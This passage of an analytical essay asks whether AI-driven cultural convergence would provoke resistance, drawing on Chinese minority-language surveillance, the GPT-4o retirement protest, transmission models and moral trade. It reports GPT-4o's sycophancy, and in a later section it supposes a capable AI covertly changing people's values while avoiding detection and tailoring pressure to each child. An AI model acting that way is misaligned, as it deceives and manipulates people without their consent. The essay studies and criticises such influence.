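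In the model of cultural transmission, such tools could help minorities by making it easier for parents to pass on a language, or by giving children more exposure to it outside the home. These benefits are still unproven. Te Hiku has shown that its software can transcribe Māori, but it has not shown that more children now speak the language.

### Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian

China is the best-documented case of a state using AI in its efforts to assimilate minorities, and most of the evidence concerns surveillance. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, published *The party's AI* (2025) with the Human Rights Foundation. On its website, The Strategist, ASPI writes that the Chinese government funds language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages "for the explicit purpose of monitoring and controlling" what people write online, in China and abroad.

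The education ministry has set up a national laboratory for this work. The laboratory says on its website that its purpose is to "maintain national stability and ethnic unity". According to a news report carried by Turkistan Times, its researchers collect text, audio, video and emojis from regions where minorities live so that they can build systems that track public opinion in Korean, Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian.

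China's ethnic unity law creates more uses for such systems. Lopez and Ottinger point out that Article 31 requires the deletion and reporting of forbidden content, while Article 52 tells local governments to strengthen early warning of ethnic "risks and hazards". Article 15 promotes the digitalisation of minority languages, which makes them easier for their speakers to use but also easier for the police to search. Lopez and Ottinger found that the state has made progress building minority-language data, but that the commercial models people use have not benefited.

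Monitoring is a form of prohibition, and in the transmission model it makes passing on a culture harder. Using AI to persuade Tibetans to feel Chinese would be different, and the closest example is DeepZang, a Tibetan-language model that China announced in November 2025. At a seminar in Inner Mongolia on 5 September 2026, participants discussed extending it to simultaneous interpretation between several languages, and its creators promised to speed up their work. *Seminar discusses upgrading China’s first Tibetan-language AI model to promote ‘ethnic integration’* (2026), from the exile publication Tibetan Review, presents this as a political project.

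DeepZang could slow linguistic assimilation while advancing political assimilation. French schoolmasters had to make Breton children learn French before they could teach them to love France, but a chatbot can present the official view of Tibetan history in fluent Tibetan. It might also keep the language in use by giving young people less reason to switch to Mandarin. There is no published study of who uses DeepZang or whether it has changed anyone's views.

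Minority representatives have protested against China's new ethnic unity law rather than the AI software. In June 2026, shortly before the law took effect, Tibetan and Uyghur representatives at a United Nations meeting urged governments to press China to repeal it (The Straits Times' *China’s new ethnic unity law legalising cultural ‘erasure’, minorities warn at UN* (2026)). Eight UN human rights experts had sent Beijing a letter about the law that April. Lopez and Ottinger note that the experts did not mention AI among their concerns.

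People inside Tibet or Xinjiang can't safely tell a pollster or a foreign reporter what they think of a state chatbot, so their silence doesn't show that they accept it. The exiles who do speak may feel more strongly than those who stayed. If some families have responded by teaching more Tibetan at home, they have good reason to hide it, because the government forbids parents to instil "detrimental" ideas.

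### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The clearest popular backlash over an AI's character came from users who wanted to keep a model they liked. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users mourned it by a name they had given it. Others objected to how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, calling that choice a basic right.

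Lai then tested whether posts that complained about lost choice also talked more about rights, consent or having a say.

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Share that also made a rights-based protest |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Choice taken away | 41 | 14.6% |
| Coercion, with words such as "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% |

The jump fits reactance theory, but it is based on 16 of 31 posts, and people angry enough to write "forced" will probably also write about rights. Talk of grief and friendship did not rise in the same way. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users thought.

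The protesters were objecting to a company's sudden change rather than to cultural convergence. They had all become attached to one AI personality, made in San Francisco, and wanted to keep it. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, so people may have missed the model at least in part because it agreed with them. A campaign for cultural convergence that worked through a well-liked assistant could therefore gain defenders. If a government later tried to remove that assistant to protect the national culture, its own citizens might feel attacked by the removal rather than by the assistant.

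The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement but did not prevent it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by the company's own figures, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Those users were devoted, but they could not preserve the model themselves, as a community might preserve its traditions in its own school or church, because OpenAI owned the only copy.

### One world culture or several blocs?

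These reactions make it harder for any single set of values to spread everywhere through AI, but they could still make people more alike within each country or group of countries. An example with four countries shows how both can happen. If each country has a score from 0 to 100 on some value and the four are split into two blocs, the total variance of the scores, a standard measure of spread, is the variance within the blocs plus the variance between them.

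| | Countries' positions | Within blocs | Between blocs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20, 40 and 60, 80 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Each bloc meets in the middle | 30, 30 and 70, 70 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Each bloc copies its more extreme member | 20, 20 and 80, 80 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Both blocs become completely uniform in the second and third rows. The world as a whole becomes slightly more alike when each bloc's members compromise, and much more divided when they follow a leader with unusual values.

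China comes closest to an AI bloc, since its rules prescribe values for every public chatbot and allow the state to block foreign ones. The United States is much less like a bloc. Its order on "woke AI" came from one side of a domestic political dispute, a later president could revoke it, and private users can still choose a chatbot with different politics. Singapore has built on both American and Chinese models, which is evidence against a division of the world into two closed blocs.

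AI also didn't start the regional pattern. Jackson and Medvedev found that the values of neighbouring countries were growing more alike while values worldwide were moving apart, using surveys that mostly predate chatbots. Government rules and national AI models might strengthen that trend, but the evidence so far covers only what governments require of AI systems and doesn't show how people's values have changed.

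If AI splits into national blocs, small minorities could lose the most, because a government can use a national model both to protect the country's dominant culture from foreign influence and to impose it on minorities at home. In China, the rules that let the government keep American chatbots out of Tibet also require Tibetan chatbots offered to the public to uphold the Core Socialist Values.

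## Would convergence driven by AI meet more resistance than a state campaign, or less?

Governments, churches and Māori broadcasters objected to AI because they could tell whose values or interests it served. A family whose daughter spends every afternoon with an AI tutor may not know whose values or interests it serves, and no official has banned anything the family could defend. But some other differences between AI and a state campaign make resistance more likely.

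The table compares AI with a typical school campaign. The last column is a rough judgement of how well the historical cases support the expected effect.

| Feature | State campaign | AI | Likely effect on resistance | Historical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Laws with known dates | Often unnoticed | Less | Fair for anger, weak for what parents do |
| Personal tailoring | One curriculum for everyone | Different for each user | Less | Very weak |
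| Identifiable opponent | A government | A company, a foreign state or nobody | Less, unless people suspect an enemy | Fair, but hard to separate from war |
| Rewards | Jobs, often years later | Immediate help | Less | Good for jobs, weaker for AI |
| Enforcement | Fines, inspectors, police | None by a company, possibly a lot by a state | Depends on who runs it | Mixed |
| Speed | A generation or more | Possibly months | Unclear | Weak |
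| Reach into the home | Little, unless the state removes children | Talks to children at home | Less if it competes with parents, more if it helps them | Good that homes matter, none on machines |
| Choice between rivals | Usually one main school system | Several assistants | More people leave, fewer fight | Fair |

The most important difference is probably that AI can reach children at home. Ohio could ban German lessons at school, but parents could still send a boy to Sunday school. North American governments overcame this kind of parental influence only by taking Indigenous children away from their families. An AI that tells a five-year-old bedtime stories reaches the child at home with the parents' permission. But the parents usually choose the assistant, and they can ask it to tell the stories in their own language.

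AI also differs from a state campaign in that people can benefit from it without assimilating. A Breton peasant had to learn French to get some jobs, but a farmer who asks an assistant about a sick cow gets the same answer whatever language he speaks at home. If the assistant translates well, he can even sell to Parisians without learning French, which removes one of the old rewards for assimilating.

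There is almost no historical evidence on how tailoring a campaign to each family affects resistance, because no state could write a separate curriculum for every family. Turkey did offer schooling that suited devout families as a group when it expanded Islamic schools, and those families then enrolled more of their daughters. In the large British experiment on chatbots, though, tailoring the arguments to each person added little to their effect.

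A fast change gives a community less time to found schools and newspapers to resist it, but people are also more likely to notice it. ChatGPT users protested within hours when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, whereas French took several generations to spread through the villages of France.

Enforcement depends on who controls the AI. A company can't fine parents for ignoring its chatbot, but a government could use AI to find language classes that parents hold in secret.

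People who object to one AI assistant can switch to a rival instead of fighting it. Prussian Catholics and Indonesian Muslims also had alternatives to the state's schools, but those needed buildings and teachers, while switching assistants takes a minute. But choice protects a culture only if the assistants differ. In a simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, two people never meet, but their assistants learn from each other's output. When the assistants learn much faster from each other than from their users, they become alike, and neither comes to match its own user's values.

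### Machine-made culture and the case for less resistance

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their culture without anyone planning it. The paper treats a culture as a collection of ideas and customs that compete to spread. Until now, these needed people to adopt them and pass them on. This gave people some protection, because customs that helped a community tended to spread and those that ruined it tended to disappear along with it.

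AI can write, select and pass on ideas by itself, whereas the printing press still relied on people to write the books and decide which to read. An idea might therefore spread because machines reproduce it easily rather than because it does people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, what they wrote entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instruction could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

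People would have good reasons to go along with such a change at each step. An AI companion is endlessly patient, and an AI song costs almost nothing. Once most conversation and entertainment pass through AI, a person who refuses to use it loses touch with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. Societies learn to recognise new dangers, as they did with spam and addictive games, but AI could change a culture faster than people learn to recognise the danger.

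*Memetic Capture* calls cultural loss "self-concealing". A worker knows when he has lost his job, but culture shapes what people want, so if AI changes both a culture and the standards by which its members judge it, they may never feel that they have lost anything.

That argument is too strong if it means nobody will notice the change. Change rarely reaches everyone at once, so people can compare themselves with their grandparents, their neighbours or old books. Breton speakers know that Breton is dying, even though many chose to speak French to their children. The argument is also hard to test, because people who don't complain may not have noticed a loss, or may welcome the change.

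Kulveit and colleagues write that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more expressive than ever, with more elaborate traditional art and digital media to share it, yet have little influence within modern states. Human culture as a whole might likewise flourish while AI gains most of the influence over its direction. But Indigenous people noticed their loss of influence and built political movements in response, so the comparison only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues' case.

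People can also adopt a machine's ideas willingly without becoming more alike. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. According to *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, professionals' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, as measured by a later program, but improved sharply after AlphaGo. Players also began to invent moves unlike either the old human ones or AlphaGo's. They had little reason to resist moves that won games. Values can't be tested this way, though, so nobody can prove to a family that a machine's way of life is better.

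The case for less resistance is also stronger for drift than for engineered convergence. In the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies, governments and lonely people each follow their own interests. A deliberate campaign needs someone who knows its goal, and that person can talk to a journalist. Once people learn whose goal it is, they have someone to oppose. American partisans were harder to persuade when they thought ChatGPT favoured the other side.

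Finally, people might object but be unable to do anything about it. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes, work in government and serve in the army, which gives protesters some power. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to need its citizens less, as oil-rich states already do. It could also use AI to predict protests and stop them before they start. A lack of protest in such a country would be evidence that the policing was effective rather than that people were content.

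If societies do eventually resist convergence driven by AI, a weak initial reaction may only mean that the backlash will come later. France's regional movements grew strongest when most of their supporters already spoke French. A movement against AI's influence could likewise begin after people had lost much of what it wanted to protect.

### Cheap isolation and the case for more

The opposite case starts from optimistic assumptions: people keep control of AI, power stays widely shared, everyone has enough to live on, and no authority decides how much outside influence an AI must let through. Even then, AI could make the outside world more frightening and much easier to shut out.

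The fear would be reasonable. If an AI can study a person and design a way to manipulate him for $5, instead of $50,000 of expert time, then almost everyone becomes worth targeting, not only the rich. Media companies and political movements could also test thousands of versions of a message to find the one people find hardest to ignore.

AI could help a strict religious community stay isolated. Such a community now has only a small number of its own books and teachers, and its children may struggle to find work outside. With AI, it could have as many good novels, films and tutors as it wanted, all consistent with its beliefs, and software that reads every message a child receives. If nobody needs a job, difficulty finding work would no longer be a drawback of isolation. If medicine greatly extends lives, the elders who made the rules might stay in charge for centuries.

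The argument also assumes that most people would rather keep a belief central to their identity than adopt whatever they would believe if they were wiser. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, likewise suspect that many people would find their better-informed selves alien and ignore their advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can tell them how to act on it, and people may choose their AI advisers the same way.

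History gives this case fair support. Orthodox communities in Eastern Europe cut themselves off when emancipation made it easier to leave, and Indonesian Muslims built more schools when the state built its own. But few groups isolated themselves so thoroughly, partly because it cost so much. Home schooling is legal throughout the United States, yet most religious parents there send their children to ordinary schools. AI could change their minds if cost is the main reason, but not if they want their children to have friends outside the faith.

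A closed community would also have to stop its members from talking to other AIs. A curious teenager might ask an honest chatbot about her religion, and over many conversations it might change her mind. Governments could protect her access to such chatbots by banning assistants that block all others. But her parents may see little difference between a chatbot that would persuade her to leave her faith and one that would scam her out of her savings, and they could reasonably want their own AI to monitor both. The law would determine whether parents may do this, as it now does for home schooling.

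Constant monitoring could also backfire on the parents. Reactance applies to families as well as governments, and a boy whose family reads all his messages has clearly lost a freedom he could try to win back.

A community that buys its tutors and novels from an AI company may let in some of the influence it wanted to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to an assistant that learns from its user but is also drawn towards values $C$ chosen by the developer. If $w$ is the strength of the developer's pull, the assistant's estimate of the user's values settles at

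$$M = \frac{\lambda V + wC}{\lambda + w}$$

When $w$ equals $\lambda$, the estimate lies halfway between the user and the developer. Suppose two groups' surroundings favour values of $+1$ and $-1$, and the developer is at zero. If $w=\lambda=0.1$, the assistant's influence is $\alpha=0.1$, and the pull from each group's surroundings is 0.05, the groups end up at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, which halves the gap between them even if they never meet.

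People in the model use an assistant less when its estimate is far from their values, which is the closest the model comes to representing resistance. At the model's usual settings, a gap of 0.5 reduces use to 29%, or to 78% if the assistant flatters people so well that they perceive only a fifth of the gap. But using the assistant less doesn't weaken its pull on people's values. In reality, someone who stopped using an assistant would escape most of its influence, so the model probably overstates convergence.

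In another simulation, people regularly replace their contacts with the ten people whose values are closest to their own. Distinct clusters form instead of one blended culture. Nobody in these clusters reacts against anything, so separation alone isn't a backlash.

### Both cases in the transmission model

Both arguments fit the model of cultural transmission, in which a child keeps the parents' culture with probability $P=m+(1-m)d$. Here $m$ is the chance of picking up the culture outside the home, $d=v(1-m)$ is the parents' effort, and $v$ is their attachment to the culture divided by the difficulty of passing it on. AI could lower $m$ by filling a child's day with the majority's culture, but it could also raise $v$ by making the parents' culture easier to pass on.

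| What AI does | $v$ | $m$ | Children who keep the culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 49.6% |
| Crowds out the culture outside the home | 0.4 | 0.1 | 42.4% |
| Halves parents' costs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 69.2% |
| Does both, and parents notice the loss outside | 0.8 | 0.1 | 74.8% |
| Does both, and parents don't notice | 0.8 | 0.1 | 60.4% |
| Does both, and also halves parents' attachment | 0.4 | 0.1 | 42.4% |

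These are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured what AI does to $m$ or to parents' costs.

Without help from AI, these parents can't make up for the cut in $m$, and the share falls by about 7 points. If AI halves their costs, the same cut raises the share by about 6 points. The cut backfires only if costs fall by more than 36%. If they fell by 64%, parents would choose $d=1$ and every child would keep the culture, which is how the model represents a sealed community.

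Cheaper teaching alone raises the share from 49.6% to 69.2%, so most of the rise to 74.8% is not a backlash. A researcher who compared families before and after AI could easily mistake the whole increase for one.

The last row represents the argument in *Memetic Capture*. An assistant might help a Tibetan mother write stories for her children while gradually persuading her that it doesn't much matter whether they speak Tibetan. The two effects cancel out, and the family responds to the cut as it would have without the assistant.

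Brinkmann and colleagues conjecture that people and machines together could keep a wider range of culture alive than people could alone, but also that machines could erode cultures by repeating human biases.

### Bargains instead of agreement

A campaign would need to change people's values less if those values were going to converge anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they will, but they mean a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about.

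People already agree on a lot, such as the value of health and wealth. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of both and must decide what to do with them. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so strange that people refuse to act on it, or avoid learning it. If there isn't one, they argue, nothing draws people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that everyone will agree on the best possible future, which would require agreement on many fine details, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could agree on enough to live in peace.

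They hope instead for moral trade, bargains in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved.

Cultural groups could make similar bargains. Suppose a minority gives 80 points to control of its schools and 20 to control of the language of public offices, while the majority gives them 20 and 80. If they share control of both equally, each group gets 50 points. If the minority runs its schools and the majority chooses the language, each gets 80. The groups have little to resist because neither has to change its values.

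Bargains work less well when both sides care most about the same thing. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, two people who both value worship but follow different gods have less to trade with each other than either would have with an environmentalist. Many of the campaigns that provoked resistance were about schools, which both the state and the parents wanted to control. Belgium's compromise over Catholic and state schools shows that even these disputes can be settled.

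Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make bargains easier by finding good ones and enforcing them. They also see two dangers for minorities. A majority could ban something it doesn't care about, even if a minority cares about it a great deal. A group could also threaten to destroy something it doesn't care about, such as a shrine, to extract large concessions from people who do.

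A group also needs something to offer in a bargain. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will make states less dependent on their citizens, the government may no longer need a small minority's work, taxes or votes. Trade could replace agreement between groups that both have power, but a group with no power would gain much less from it.

### Would a capable AI avoid provoking people?

An AI that could run a worldwide campaign could presumably learn from the failures of earlier ones. It would probably avoid bans, since the ban on German offended families without stopping them from teaching their children the language. It might also leave names, festivals and languages alone and change only the values it cared about. People could then be as proudly Catalan or Tatar as ever while agreeing with everyone else about politics and family life. The usual measures of backlash, such as names and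 marriages, would show no backlash.

In the transmission model, tailoring might help such an AI. Suppose half of a minority's families have $v=0.4$ and half have $v=0.8$. With $m$ at 0.3 for everyone, 59.4% of their children keep the culture. A school system that must treat all families alike can reduce that share only to 58.3%, by lowering $m$ to about 0.17. An AI tutor could set $m$ separately for each child. At best, it could reduce the share to 54.4%, by cutting $m$ to zero for the less attached families and *raising* it to 0.375 for the more attached ones, whose parents would then do less to pass on the culture.

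Even this campaign barely affects the determined families. About 69% of their children keep the culture with or without it, because their parents respond to stronger pressure by putting more effort into teaching it. To lower that share, the AI would have to make the parents care less or make it harder for them to teach.

Foresight is also limited, because the historical record contains only a few dozen campaigns and researchers still disagree about what effects several of them had. Secrecy also makes failure worse. Suppose a hidden campaign would weaken a minority's identity by 10 points if it stayed hidden but strengthen it by 15 if exposed. On average, it would weaken that identity only if the chance of exposure were below 40%. With a 5% chance of exposure each year, the cumulative chance would pass 40% in the tenth year. The campaign against German-Americans was open, so their reaction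 may understate how people would feel on learning that an assistant they trusted had been secretly influencing them for years.

An AI trained on a document like Anthropic's constitution might refuse to do any of this, though training doesn't guarantee that. A more capable AI would make covert methods more tempting to a developer or state that wanted convergence, because those methods would be more likely to work.

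### Influence without consent

A lack of complaints would not make a successful AI campaign legitimate. People consent to an influence only if they know about it and can refuse it, and covert influence prevents both. A patient who never learns that a doctor tested a drug on him hasn't agreed to the test, even if the drug cured him.

A lack of resistance wouldn't show that the new values were better. The residential schools assimilated many of their pupils, and they did harm whether or not those pupils later rebelled. Resistance doesn't prove that a change is bad, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under British pressure, and slave owners certainly resisted that.

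Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a campaign to change their values is a poor test, because a successful campaign has changed the values they judge it by. But if only their earlier values counted, almost no moral change in history would pass. Tomašev and colleagues cite a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. This helps when people change by themselves, but when someone else can decide what the future selves will want, counting those selves' values rewards the manipulation.

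A fairer test may be whether people still accept a change once they know how it came about, and whether they can undo it. A woman who learns that her assistant steered her away from teaching her son Tibetan might not mind, or might be furious. Her reaction would be some evidence of whether she accepts the change, although the assistant may have influenced that too. But if her son is now twenty, she can't completely undo it, because he can no longer grow up speaking the language.

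*Memetic Capture* therefore proposes consulting people before the AI reaches them. Assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed seats for cultural minorities, would set binding rules for regulators, and companies would need permission before releasing a new kind of cultural AI. The assemblies could give minorities a say they rarely had in state campaigns. But the assemblies would also have to decide who speaks for a culture, which could silence members who want to leave it or change it.

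Kulveit and colleagues warn that state protection can also backfire. A government that decides which cultural influences its citizens may receive from AI gains great power over how they understand the world.
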